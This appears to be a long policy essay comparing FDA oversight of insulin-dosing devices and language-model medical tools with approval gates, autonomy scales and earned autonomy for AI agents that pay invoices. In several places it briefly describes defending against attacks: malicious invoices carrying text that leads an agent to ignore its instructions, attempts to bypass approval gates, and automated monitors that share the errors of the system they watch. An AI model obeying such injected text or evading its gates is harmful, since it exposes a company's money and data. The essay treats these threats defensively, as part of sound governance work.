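Patients now get the algorithm through twiist, the system that Sequel sells with DEKA's pump. Tidepool says an equivalent version of Tidepool Loop is currently available on twiist and may come to other devices. Diabettech's *A “twiist” of Fate* (2026), a post on a specialist blog, dates the launch to July 2025 and cites a rough estimate of 2,000 to 5,000 users by that December. Medical Device Network reports that twiist works with two makers' sensors. The home-built version has also continued. In September 2025,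 the volunteer group Loop and Learn (2025) was advertising a discussion with people who had moved from Loop to twiist, and it described twiist as using an earlier form of the algorithm.

Diabeloop (2026) announced in January that its DBLG2 controller would also run on the twiist pump. Diabettech expects a full US launch in 2027. The pump could then run either Loop, which relies on the user to enter meals, or DBLG2, which handles missed entries better. The pump's autonomy would depend on which software the user and their doctor choose.

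### The parallel with AI agents

Companies often assemble AI agents from parts in much the same way. The agent that pays invoices might use one developer's model, another's agent software, and connections to email and banking from several more. Suppose the maker of the agent software places it in a tier for products that ask before every payment. A customer then switches off the approval gate to save time, or adds a payment tool that the gate doesn't cover. The agent can now make payments without a person's approval, but the product stays in the same tier.

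Experience with home-built insulin systems suggests that users who remove the human step aren't necessarily careless. Many of the builders were well informed, and most seem to have benefited. But they were mainly risking their own health or their child's, while someone who removes an agent's approval gate may be risking other people's money and data. That weakens the case for leaving the choice to the user.

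The FDA's approach to interchangeable parts would also be hard to copy for AI agents. The FDA can set accuracy limits for a glucose sensor because a laboratory can measure the true value, but nobody has an equally good test of whether a model is fit to handle a company's payments. DEKA Loop works only with pumps and sensors that DEKA has validated, whereas developers often design agents to accept new tools easily.

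A tier would therefore have to describe the agent as its user has set it up, including which gates are on and which tools it can reach. The maker could log those settings but can't test every combination in advance. Whoever switches off a gate would have to take over some of the maker's duties, as Tidepool did when it turned Loop into a product.

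## The FDA's 2026 proposal for generative AI, and a language model that advises on insulin

Companies that build medical devices on language models often buy the model from a developer who can change it at any time, and even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. The main idea in the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, is to grade each device function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

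The paper contains 26 questions for public comment and is neither guidance nor policy. The FDA leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches it describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the FDA can set policy through individual decisions. The first change control plans, for example, date from 2020, before Congress had authorised them.

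### Independence and harm

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four positions on the independence axis: non-directive information, action-directing information, action under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The other axis runs from limited to severe harm. The table places the FDA's examples on this grid.

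| What the function does | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives non-directive information | Risk score for a future cardiovascular event | Measurement that the user can't check |
| Gives action-directing information | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to seek emergency care for chest pain, how to adjust background insulin |
| Acts under a professional's supervision | Antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Clot-dissolving treatment for stroke |
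| Acts fully autonomously | Antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Clot-dissolving treatment for stroke |

Some of these placements are interpretations. The FDA uses the risk score only to illustrate non-directive information. It compares strep throat with stroke at similar levels of supervision, so those two examples could go in either of the bottom two rows. The comparison itself makes sense because the wrong antibiotic usually does limited harm, while a clot-dissolving drug can cause fatal bleeding in the brain.

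Grading only by the human step would give both kinds of information the same grade, because a person still has to act on them. Supervised action is harder to grade, because "supervision" could mean signing each prescription or only being able to cancel it afterwards.

The grid also can't rank every pair of functions. Is an instruction to raise an insulin dose riskier than an autonomous prescription for strep throat? The insulin instruction can do more harm, but the prescription takes effect without a check. The checking model from earlier gives one way to compare them. If the person never spoils a right output, the average harm per output is:

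p × (1 − c) × harm per uncaught error

Suppose the insulin software has an error rate p of 0.1%, the patient catches half of the errors (a catch rate c of 0.5), and each uncaught error does 100 units of harm. The average harm is 0.001 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.05 units. The antibiotic software has the same average harm, 0.01 × 1 × 5 = 0.05 units, if it is wrong 1% of the time, nobody checks it, and each error does 5 units of harm.

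The FDA's two axes roughly cover the catch rate and the harm, but not how often the device is wrong. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which combines the severity of harm with its probability. Independence is only one factor in that probability. The FDA would presumably learn the error rate from testing, so the grid works better for deciding how much testing a device needs than for measuring its risk.

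Covington also points out that the FDA does not explain which generative AI functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to device classes I to III.

### When information becomes an instruction

The FDA suggests treating directiveness as a continuum. An app gives general information if it tells a patient that high morning glucose can mean too little background insulin. If it adds that the patient's own average is 165 mg/dL, the information becomes personal. If it then mentions that people with such readings usually go from 20 units to 22, it has in effect recommended a dose. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can be directive even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should".

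Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't change this, because the patient still has the number and can inject 22 units that evening, weeks before the next appointment. The disclaimer suggests a human step, but to create one, the app would have to withhold the number until the doctor approved it.

Conversations add another problem because they can start with general questions and end with a recommended dose. The FDA is therefore considering whole conversations as they might realistically develop. If a patient has five plausible replies at each of ten points, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, possible conversations. A company can't test them all, so it has to test a sample, which should include patients who keep pressing for a dose.

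The FDA also considers who reads the output. It may treat errors in software for patients as more serious, because patients are less able to notice them, and it asks about generalists who use tools in a specialist's field. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) connects these concerns to the existing criterion that a professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation. But the FDA's discussion paper leaves that existing policy unchanged, and its own framework doesn't match the policy exactly.

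Directing someone to a doctor can also be the wrong advice. If 50 of 1,000 people with chest pain need emergency care, a tool that sends everyone to hospital misses none of the 50 but causes 950 unnecessary visits. The FDA counts these visits as harm because they cause anxiety, use resources and can make people stop trusting the tool.

### Testing a device like a doctor

MedTech Dive reports that the FDA thinks some generative AI devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. Medical schools have a similar problem, since they can't test a doctor on every future patient. The FDA is considering an approach like theirs, which it calls competency-based evaluation.

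The maker would begin with benchmarks, which are large sets of test cases with pass marks fixed in advance. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas the benchmarks could cover, including recognising emergencies, staying within the device's purpose, calculating doses and giving consistent answers when someone rewords a question. A device that refuses too many reasonable requests would also fail. The maker would test the finished product, because a model that does well on its own may do worse with the maker's instructions and tools.

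Clinical confirmation would follow, for which the maker might run the device on old patient records or use "shadow deployment", in which the device works on live cases but its outputs don't affect care. The maker could also use trained actors, expert review of real cases or a prospective study, though the FDA would not always require a prospective study. For questions without a single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician.

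The comparison with doctors has limits. Examiners can usually assume that a doctor who answers a hard question about insulin would also handle an easy one. A language model's failures may be less predictable, so a good average score is weaker evidence that it will handle the next case well. Matching the median clinician is also a low standard if the software, unlike a group of doctors who make different mistakes, repeats the same one for thousands of patients.

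### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and check whether performance worsens as the patients or the model change.

Innolitics strongly supports this. It argues that a study before release covers one version of the software in one group of patients, while monitoring covers the software people use. It also warns that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics is a consultancy that builds and submits such devices, so it would benefit from the change, but its point about versions is good.

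Like the audits described earlier, random reviews can miss rare, serious errors. If a device gives 10,000 outputs a day and one in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, it produces about 30 dangerous outputs a month. Clinicians who review a random 300 outputs each month have about a 3% chance of seeing any of them. To find these errors, the maker needs incident reports or a way to pick out suspicious cases. Patients remain at risk until someone finds the fault. FDA Law Blog adds that the FDA may need new legal powers to carry out its monitoring ideas.

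The FDA asks whether another machine could do the monitoring, and recognises that someone would have to evaluate that supervisor too. An automated supervisor could read every output, and the classifier in Anthropic's coding experiment caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But a supervisor may make the same mistakes as the device. Suppose a device makes 100 errors and its supervisor normally catches 90% of them, missing 10. If 50 of the errors occur because both machines apply the same guideline wrongly, the supervisor misses all 50 plus 5 of the others, for a total of 55. For benchmark tests, the FDA's proposed principles would require a language model that grades answers to be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer. The same rule would make sense for supervisors.

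The paper treats agents separately. Hall Render explains that an agent for paperwork or scheduling may not be a device, but one that controls another device or takes clinically significant action could be. The FDA asks whether several linked actions, the use of outside tools and fewer chances for human review call for extra oversight. Its proposed benchmark would test whether agents recognise tool errors and keep their plans within safe limits. It would also test whether they stop for a person before irreversible actions, which is an approval gate limited to those actions.

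### More than 500 comments

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, whose advice varied widely. The business federation's comment, U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), supports the two axes but warns against sharp boundaries between positions. If a small change in how a company describes its device greatly reduces the regulatory burden, companies may design their devices to avoid crossing the boundary instead of to address the risk.

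On the new grid, a company might realistically replace "take 22 units" with "most people like you take 22 units" in the hope of a lower grade. The FDA's existing distinction between cardiovascular predictions for the next 24 hours and those for the longer term already gives companies a similar reason to reword their outputs. The continuum partly addresses this, since the FDA would judge what the output does rather than its wording.

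However, the Chamber also asks for clear, objective criteria with worked examples. These requests are hard to satisfy together, because a clear criterion usually sets a cutoff. As a compromise, the FDA could raise its evidence requirements in small steps, for example by asking for more test cases as the possible harm increased. A company would then gain little by moving its product just below a cutoff.

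The Chamber also opposes presuming that tools for patients are riskier. It contrasts information for a future appointment with a recommendation to change a medicine immediately. That distinction is sensible, but an app that adjusts insulin falls into the second category. The Chamber objects to the word "competency" and would prefer tests of specific tasks that don't imply general ability.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. Making developers responsible would remove one use of the human step, giving the law someone to blame. It also fits the evidence on automation bias, since it makes little sense to hold doctors responsible for a kind of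 error they rarely catch. But developers often can't see what happened to the patient, so hospitals would still have to report outcomes.

### How UpDoc divides the work

Eight months before the discussion paper, on 23 December 2025, the FDA had cleared UpDoc, a prescription phone app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. FDA (2025), the clearance letter with the company's summary, describes the process:

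1. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rules for changing the dose.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, doses, meals and symptoms by voice, chat or keypad. A meter or sensor can also send the readings.
3. Software applies the clinician's rules and calculates the next dose.
4. The app gives the patient the instruction, and the patient injects the insulin.

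Innolitics describes UpDoc as a language model wrapped around a fixed protocol. The FDA's documents mention a conversational "UpDoc Agent" but never use the term "language model". The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. The disagreement may be over what counts as a generative AI device, because the part of UpDoc that calculates the dose isn't generative.

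Suppose the clinician's plan starts at 20 units of background insulin and adds 2 units if three morning readings average above 130 mg/dL. A patient reports 158, 165 and 172. The average is 165, so the software raises the dose to 22 units. It would do the same every time for those readings, and a tester can check the rule with a list of sample readings.

The conversation is less predictable. If the app records a spoken 115 as 150 on three mornings, it raises the dose of someone who was already on target. One such mistake does limited damage because, by default, a dose can change by at most 20% at a time. But repeated mistakes can add up, as they do with a stuck glucose sensor. If a plan allowed a 20% increase every three days, the fastest schedule in the summary, five wrong increases would take the dose from 20 units to about 50 in 15 days.

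The clinician's maximum dose might stop this sooner. The patient would probably also feel unwell, and reporting a symptom can change the dose or lock the app with an instruction to seek medical attention. A closed loop has similar safeguards, although the app relies on the patient to report the symptom.

### What UpDoc had to show

The FDA's review took 85 days, compared with 767 for Tidepool Loop. In its decision summary, the FDA wrote "Not applicable" under "Clinical Studies". The company provided software and cybersecurity tests, along with usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the important tasks safely.

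UpDoc could do this because it used the 510(k) route, in which a new device is compared with an older one, called a predicate. Its predicate was a dose calculator called d-Nav. Both are in class II under a regulation originally written for software that predicts lung function. The FDA considered their intended use the same, although the d-Nav app has no voice or chat and increases doses at most once a week. The decision summary includes no clinical results for d-Nav either. Any such results would apply only partly to UpDoc, because it follows whatever rules the clinician chooses.

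UpDoc also has an approved change control plan, which lets the company add carbohydrate counting, corrections before meals and new languages without another application, as long as the same inputs always produce the same dose. Glucose values imported from a new source must match manually entered ones exactly. The summary gives no similar pass mark for how accurately the app records what patients say. A company could test this without giving anyone insulin. By the usual rule of thumb, about 3,000 spoken readings without a mistake would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000.

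### Does the injection explain the missing trial?

Closed-loop systems deliver the same drug, insulin, but the main ones went through trials with more than 100 people before the FDA allowed them. The obvious explanation for the difference is that UpDoc's patients still inject the insulin themselves. Other insulin products can help test this explanation.

| Product | Who delivers the insulin | How it sets the dose | Main evidence |
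|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ, 2019 | Pump | New type of controller | Randomised trial with 168 people |
| DEKA Loop, 2024 | Pump | Version of a cleared algorithm | Simulated comparison with that algorithm |
| UpDoc, 2025 | Patient | Clinician's fixed rules | Software and usability tests |

DEKA Loop adjusts background insulin without a person approving each change, yet its maker could rely on a comparison with Tidepool Loop, which already had clinical data. Whether a machine that acts alone needs a new trial therefore depends largely on whether the FDA has already accepted a similar enough device.

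If UpDoc's language model chose the dose itself, the patient would still inject the insulin, so the human step would be the same. But this change would fall outside UpDoc's approved plan, which requires fixed dosing logic, and the FDA would be very unlikely to accept the product as equivalent to d-Nav without clinical evidence. The fixed dosing rules and the predicate, d-Nav, therefore seem to explain more of the difference than the injection does.

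The injection still matters, partly because it determines which rules apply. The FDA's controller regulation requires clinical data, but it covers only software that sends commands to a pump. The injection also slows dose changes. With UpDoc, the dose rises every few days at most, while a closed loop can change delivery every five minutes. UpDoc also excludes people with type 1 diabetes, who depend most on precise dosing.

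The injection is probably a weak check on the dose, though, because the person following the app's instructions may not know whether 22 units is right. UpDoc also removes another human step, which someone who looked only at who holds the syringe would miss, because the clinician approves the rules once and not each change of dose.

On the FDA's later grid, UpDoc and the imaginary version whose language model chose the dose would both be action-directing and near the severe end, like the paper's own example of background insulin. They would differ mainly in how often they were wrong and how easily testers could detect the errors, which the grid leaves out. Skipping a clinical trial seems defensible for UpDoc's dose calculation but less so for its conversation with patients, because the FDA's summary doesn't show how often the app misunderstands a patient or misstates a dose.

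### A language model that controls the pump

Researchers are already testing language models without the fixed rules and without a person injecting the insulin. In *DiabAgent*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) let a language model control simulated insulin pumps for simulated people with type 1 diabetes. The agent reads the glucose sensor, estimates how glucose will change, chooses an action and decides when to check again. It also keeps notes on how each person responds. The paper mentions LLM-T1D, an earlier system that used a language model trained to imitate a dosing program and explain its decisions, also in simulation.

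The main test had 212 tasks, each lasting 72 simulated hours, with problems such as illness, exercise, faulty sensors and leaking tubing. Nobody told the agent about meals, so the task was close to a full closed loop. The researchers scored each run from 0 to 100:

score = 0.50 × time in range + 0.35 × low-glucose score + 0.15 × steadiness score

The target range was narrow, at about 72 to 144 mg/dL. Claude Opus 5.5, making a decision every hour, averaged 0.50 × 54.6 + 0.35 × 97.3 + 0.15 × 81.3 = 73.5. OpenAPS, the home-built system described earlier, scored 71.2 with a decision every 15 minutes. Claude Opus 5.5 kept glucose in range for about 43 minutes a day more than OpenAPS. Four other language models scored between 66.3 and 70.6.

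It is impressive that a general language model can do this at all, but the comparison favours the agent because OpenAPS only adjusted insulin. The agent could also request finger-prick tests, give sugar and replace the tubing, all of which a person would have to do in real life. In one task, a faulty sensor showed about 94 mg/dL when a finger-prick test showed 50. The agent gave 12 grams of carbohydrate and later noted that the sensor had been reading too high. It scored 72.8, against 48.5 for OpenAPS. A sleeping child could not have carried out those requests alone, so much of the system's safety would still depend on human steps.

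The agent failed badly in another task, in which the tubing leaked three times. It replaced the tubing nearly 13 hours after the first leak began, and delivery recovered. When the tubing leaked again, the agent attributed the effects to food or a change in the patient's needs and kept adding insulin. It requested 60 doses in three days but never replaced the tubing again. Glucose was in range 10.7% of the time, compared with 44.6% with OpenAPS. The agent would have passed a benchmark that tested only once whether it could find a leak.

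In a separate test with leaking tubing, the agent's score rose from 55.2 to 98.4 when it also received meal details and written descriptions of events from the person. Deciding every 15 minutes instead of every two hours added only 10.5 points. These results come from single runs, but they agree with the insulin trials, in which automated systems usually did better when people announced their meals.

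The notes also helped raise average scores over a simulated week, from 71.1 without notes from previous days to 79.0 with notes, daily reviews and feedback on earlier plans. The model's software stayed the same all week, but its dosing changed as it wrote new notes about each patient, which would complicate the FDA's approach to approved changes. A regulator would have to decide whether such learning was part of the approved device or a change to it, and how a maker could test notes the model hasn't written yet.

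Li and colleagues acknowledge that differences between their simulator and real bodies limit how far the results apply to patients. They recommend dose limits, estimates of active insulin and monitoring for low glucose. They also tried combining the agent with an ordinary closed loop that adjusted background insulin frequently. In three test cases, the combination scored 3.6 to 13.4 points higher than the closed loop alone. As in UpDoc, conventional software does the routine calculations, but here the language model can also order doses directly, and they are delivered without a person having to inject them.

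## Applying the grade to AI agents

An agent that pays a company's suppliers can also read email, edit records and write to strangers. Its owner has to decide which of these actions need a person's permission and can enforce that decision with approval gates.

### How an approval gate works

A language model can't move money by itself. It produces a tool call, which is a structured request for another program to do something. The software around the model can carry out the request, refuse it or show it to a person first. Suppose a paper supplier emails an invoice for $4,800:

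1. The agent proposes a tool call to pay $4,800 to the supplier's account.
2. A rule sorts the request. In this company, the rule allows payments of up to $500, blocks payments to accounts that aren't on file and sends everything else to a clerk.
3. The clerk compares the request with the invoice and the original order, then permits or refuses it.
4. If the clerk permits it, the software checks that nothing has changed since and sends the payment.
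5. The software logs the request, the clerk's decision and the result.

If the clerk is at lunch, the supplier waits, so the clerk has a real human step and not just a veto.

The rule has to run outside the model. A company can write "ask before paying more than $500" in the agent's instructions, but the model may misread them, or a malicious invoice may contain text that leads it to ignore them. Shajari (2026) makes this point in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* and describes a gate that can permit a request, deny it, hold it until a missing condition is satisfied, such as a compliance check, or escalate it to someone with the authority to decide.

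Approvals can also go out of date. In one of Shajari's examples, a trade is authorised and queued, but the agent's trading limit falls before the trade goes out. A program that relies on the earlier approval will still make the trade. A company that approves invoices on Monday and pays them on Friday has the same problem. Shajari proposes marking each approval with the version of the limits it was based on, and rejecting the approval if that version is no longer current. An approval can also carry a code calculated from the amount, the account and other details, so that the approval becomes invalid if anyone changes them. Shajari tested the version check with a simulated broker but did not test the code.

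The person approving an agent's actions has to be able to review them properly. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a set of recommendations from the Singapore government agency IMDA, advises companies to keep approval requests short and clear instead of showing people long logs. For a complicated plan, it suggests letting the person edit it before the agent proceeds. Because of approval fatigue, it also recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works.

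### One agent, several grades

The invoice agent needs a different setting for each kind of action. A cautious company might choose these:

| Action | What a mistake could do | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Little, if the data stay inside the company | Agent acts alone |
| Email a supplier | Reveal confidential information | Agent acts alone with standard messages, otherwise approval |
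| Pay a known supplier up to $500 | Lose a small sum | Agent acts alone, within a total limit |
| Pay a known supplier more than $500 | Lose a large sum | Approval |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Send every later payment to the wrong account | Clerk only |

A single label such as "asks before paying" would hide most of this. Suppose the company required the clerk's approval for payments but let the agent change bank details freely. A fraudster could write that the paper supplier had moved to a new bank, and the agent might update the record. The clerk would then see a payment that matched the account on file and probably approve it.

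Work on governing agents increasingly breaks permission into smaller parts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides a system's authority into rights to access data, make inferences, use tools and take actions. For banks, *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes handling an agent's actions in four ways, depending on the amount, the risk and whether the bank can reverse the action. The agent would carry out small, reversible actions alone. Staff would review intermediate ones afterwards and approve larger ones beforehand, and the agent could not take some actions at all. The proposal leaves the thresholds, which are the hard part, to future work.

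An insurer or a customer may still want one grade for the whole agent. The safest basis is the most harmful action the agent can take without approval. For the agent in the table, that is probably a small payment or an email. If the agent could also change bank details without approval, its grade would have to reflect that, however carefully the clerk checked payments.

### Where the main scales put the human step

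Most published scales measure something broader than the human step. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver gets involved only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the logs and switch the agent off.

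The first four levels keep a human step before consequential actions, and the fifth removes it. The intermediate levels differ mainly in who does the planning. An agent that needs approval for every payment and one that needs it only for payments above $500 could both have a user who acts as approver.

The five levels only describe agents, but the paper also proposes autonomy certificates, with which an outside body would set the highest level at which a particular agent may operate. To find out how much help an agent needs, the body could test it alone, then add human involvement until it succeeded often enough. This would measure how reliable the agent is, but not how much harm it does when it fails.

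In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil distinguish what an agent can do from what its owner allows. Their scale has five levels of permission. At A1, the agent carries out single tasks when someone calls on it. At A2, it only advises. At A3, it carries out several steps under supervision. At A4, it pursues a goal within fixed limits without anyone approving individual steps. At A5, people set only the policies. A separate capability score limits the permission level, and the company then lowers that level until the risk is acceptable.

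Two of the company's systems operate one level below what they could technically do. One, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, could work at A4, but the company keeps it at A3 because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The other, which helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year, stays at A2 because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. These decisions are sensible, but Zheng and colleagues leave evaluating the framework to later work, so it isn't clear how much harm the lower levels prevented.

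On this scale, the human step can disappear within a single level. An action at A3 must have a person's approval, be reversible, or come with some way of limiting the damage. An invoice agent that asks about every payment could therefore start making recoverable payments alone and still be at A3.

IMDA lists four degrees of human involvement, adapted from the five user roles. At the second degree, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount, and at the fourth, it needs none. These degrees follow the human step more closely than the other scales do. But the framework also lists payments among the irreversible actions that companies should consider requiring approval for, and it doesn't explain when a small payment can be an exception. Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model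 AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records that IMDA updated the framework in May, four months after the first version.

Shajari makes the level of autonomy one of eleven components of an agent's authority. Others include which actions the agent may take, how much it may spend, whether it may delegate and when its permission expires. This is the most precise approach, but also the hardest to summarise for a customer or a regulator.

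The risk framework by Liu and colleagues sets the most specific duties. A reviewer scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, and a single 3 puts it in the highest of three tiers. Full authority to carry out transactions scores 3, and so do irreversible actions. An agent that pays invoices would therefore probably fall in the top tier even if a clerk approved every payment. That is defensible given how poorly people can check an agent's work, but it means that keeping the clerk would not lower the agent's tier.

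| Scale | Where the human step disappears | Duties attached to a level |
|---|---|---|
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Between approver and observer | None, though a certificate could cap the level |
| Zheng and colleagues | Within A3 | Approval, reversibility or damage control at A3, stronger but less specific safeguards above it |
| IMDA | At the third degree for small payments, at the fourth for all | None for each degree, general recommendations for all agents |
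| Shajari | Separately for each action | Permission lasts only while current evidence supports it |
| Liu and colleagues | Between low and medium on the autonomy score | Logs in the lowest tier, a kill switch in the middle, outside validation in the highest |

### Safeguards borrowed from insulin devices

The scales give little detail about what should replace a particular human step. The history of insulin devices gives more, because the FDA authorised each new kind of automation with its own evidence and limits. The right-hand column below is inference, because no device regulator has written rules for agents that pay invoices.

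| What people no longer had to do | What came with the permission | Possible counterpart for an invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stop insulin during a low | Home trial, two-hour limit on each stop, further study | Bounded action: the agent may hold a suspicious payment for two days, then a clerk decides |
| Adjust background insulin | Delivery limits, return to manual mode, limits on who could use it | Bounded action and fallback: small payments to established suppliers, with a return to approvals if records are unavailable |
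| Confirm a sensor reading | Accuracy study, regular calibration, a second measurement if symptoms disagreed | Monitoring: regular comparison of the agent's entries with the original invoices, and a phone call if details conflict |
| Start correction doses | Randomised trial, 60% of the full dose at most once an hour | Staged release: larger payments for a few suppliers first, with a wait between payments |
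| Approve each dose, in closed loops generally | Fault tests, alarms, a log of readings and doses | Fault tests and logging: trials with duplicate invoices and failed transfers, and a record of every request and payment |
| Review each planned update | Change plan with tests and pass marks set in advance | Approved changes: a list of updates that the company may install if they pass set tests |

The most useful lesson may come from the first two rows, where pumps could withhold insulin on their own before they could add it. An invoice agent could likewise be allowed to hold payments on its own before it can make them. Wrongly holding a good invoice for two days might mean a late fee, while a wrong payment could cost the company the whole sum. The hold needs a time limit because suppliers who never get paid stop delivering.

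IMDA also recommends several of these counterparts, including giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, testing whether it follows policy and uses tools correctly, releasing it gradually, and monitoring it with automatic alerts. This gives the comparison some support, although much of the list is ordinary good engineering.

The comparison is weakest when someone tries to cheat. A glucose sensor fails by accident, but a fraudster who learns that the agent pays up to $500 without approval will send invoices for $490. Fault tests for agents therefore have to include deliberate attacks. Invoices are also easier to check than most agent work, because a company can compare a payment with an order and a delivery record. It may have no similar records for checking a contract that an agent negotiated.

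### From drafting payments to making them alone

Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a month, of which 600 are for $500 or less. The company starts with an agent that only drafts payments. The table gives one possible set of rules for letting the agent do more. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any regulation.

| Move | Evidence that should permit it | What should reverse it |
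|---|---|---|
| From drafting to paying after each approval | 900 blind comparisons without a serious error, a gate that withstands attacks | Any payment that a clerk didn't approve |
| To paying alone up to $500 | 3,000 reconciled payments without a serious error, a measured catch rate, tested limits | Three serious errors in a month, or any payment over a limit |
| To paying alone with later sampling | Proof that the company can recover mistaken payments, reviews that find planted errors | One serious error in a monthly sample, or a failed recovery |

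**Drafting.** While the agent drafts, a clerk makes every payment by hand. The company can test the agent by having the clerk work out 300 randomly chosen payments a month before seeing the agent's drafts. This is a better test than counting the clerk's corrections, because a clerk who sees a draft first may copy its mistakes. If three months of testing produced 900 comparisons without a serious error, the serious error rate would plausibly be no higher than about 0.3%. That is probably good enough for the next stage, in which a clerk still approves each payment.

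**Paying after approval** keeps the human step but makes it much easier to perform carelessly, since the clerk only has to click. Before letting the agent pay this way, the company should try to bypass the approval step, for example by changing an amount after approval or hiding instructions in an invoice. Afterwards, it can plant false invoices to measure how many the clerk catches.

The catch rate helps to set the limit for the next stage. If a mistaken payment loses the whole amount, and the clerk never refuses a good payment, a check saves on average:

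error rate × catch rate × amount

Suppose the agent is wrong 0.1% of the time, the clerk catches half of its errors, and each check takes $1 of the clerk's time. The check pays for itself above:

$1 ÷ (0.001 × 0.5) = $2,000

If the clerk caught only 13.6% of errors, as the testers did in Anthropic's coding experiment, the figure would rise to about $7,400. A worse check justifies a higher limit because a clerk who misses most errors adds little protection, so the company loses less by removing that check and has more need of other safeguards. The formula also assumes that errors are equally common at every amount, but fraudsters will aim just below the limit, so the company has good reason to start at $500, well under $2,000.

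**Paying alone below the limit.** To show an error rate of about 0.1%, the company needs roughly 3,000 payments without a serious error, which takes three months. It should count only payments that it has reconciled with orders, deliveries and bank statements. A clerk's approval isn't enough, because the clerk may have approved the error.

A limit on each payment isn't enough either. A fraudster who gets onto the supplier list could send 40 invoices for $490 and collect $19,600. If the agent needed approval to pay any supplier more than $1,000 a month, it would pay only two of those invoices on its own. The company also needs a limit on the daily total, just as an insulin controller needs limits on both each dose and total delivery. If the 600 small invoices average $200, the agent pays about $5,700 per working day, so a daily limit of $8,000 leaves some room. In the worst case, the company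 loses $8,000 if it reconciles its accounts daily and $40,000 if it does so once every five working days.

The rule for reversing this move should detect a real rise in the error rate without being triggered by chance. With 600 payments a month and an error rate of 0.1%, three or more errors would occur by chance in about 2% of months. If the error rate rose to 1%, they would occur in about 94% of months. Three errors in a month is therefore a reasonable trigger, as long as reconciliation finds nearly all errors.

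Shajari warns that attackers might exploit an automatic reversal by producing bad evidence so that an agent keeps losing its authority. A fraudster who sent hundreds of obviously false invoices could push all 1,000 payments back to the clerks, who would have to rush. The company can reduce this risk by restoring the clerks' approval only for the affected suppliers or types of payment, unless the gate itself has failed.

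**Paying alone with later sampling.** In the last stage, clerks approve nothing in advance and review some payments afterwards. If the company loses all of a mistaken payment, as the formula above assumes, this looks like a bad idea for large sums, because a $1 check on a $50,000 payment saves $25 on average. If the company could recover 95% of a mistaken payment, the check would pay for itself only above $40,000 instead of $2,000.

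How easily a mistaken payment can be recovered depends mostly on who received it. A regular supplier can deduct an overpayment from the next invoice, while a stranger may empty the account within hours. Checking a sample of payments afterward is therefore suitable for regular suppliers whose accounts haven't changed. The first payment to a new account should probably always require human approval, even if the agent has an excellent record.

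Checking only a sample also makes a rising error rate harder to notice. Suppose clerks review 100 of the 1,000 payments each month. If the error rate rose to 1%, the sample would contain three or more errors in only about 8% of months, so the earlier trigger would rarely work. A trigger of one error would catch the rise in 63% of months, but it would also raise a false alarm in about 10% of months when the error rate was still 0.1%.

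Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, they examine UK rules on online content, data protection and financial services, along with the EU's AI Act, and argue that supervision after the event becomes ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI. That conclusion seems too strong for recoverable payments to known suppliers. It fits much better where an agent can do lasting harm before anyone reviews its work, such as by publishing customers' data.

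### The case for earned autonomy

These rules are an example of earned autonomy, in which an agent gets more freedom as it builds a good record and loses that freedom if the record worsens. Zheng and colleagues describe how their drilling-data system could start by giving advice, move to supervised action as the company gained confidence and improved its ability to undo mistakes, and return to giving advice if conditions changed.

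The main argument for earned autonomy is that the evidence comes from the company's own work. A general benchmark may contain no invoices from this company's suppliers, but three months of drafts contain thousands. The company also collects this evidence while mistakes still do little harm. If it had to choose one permanent setting on the first day, it would either pay clerks to check trivial payments forever or trust an agent it had never tested.

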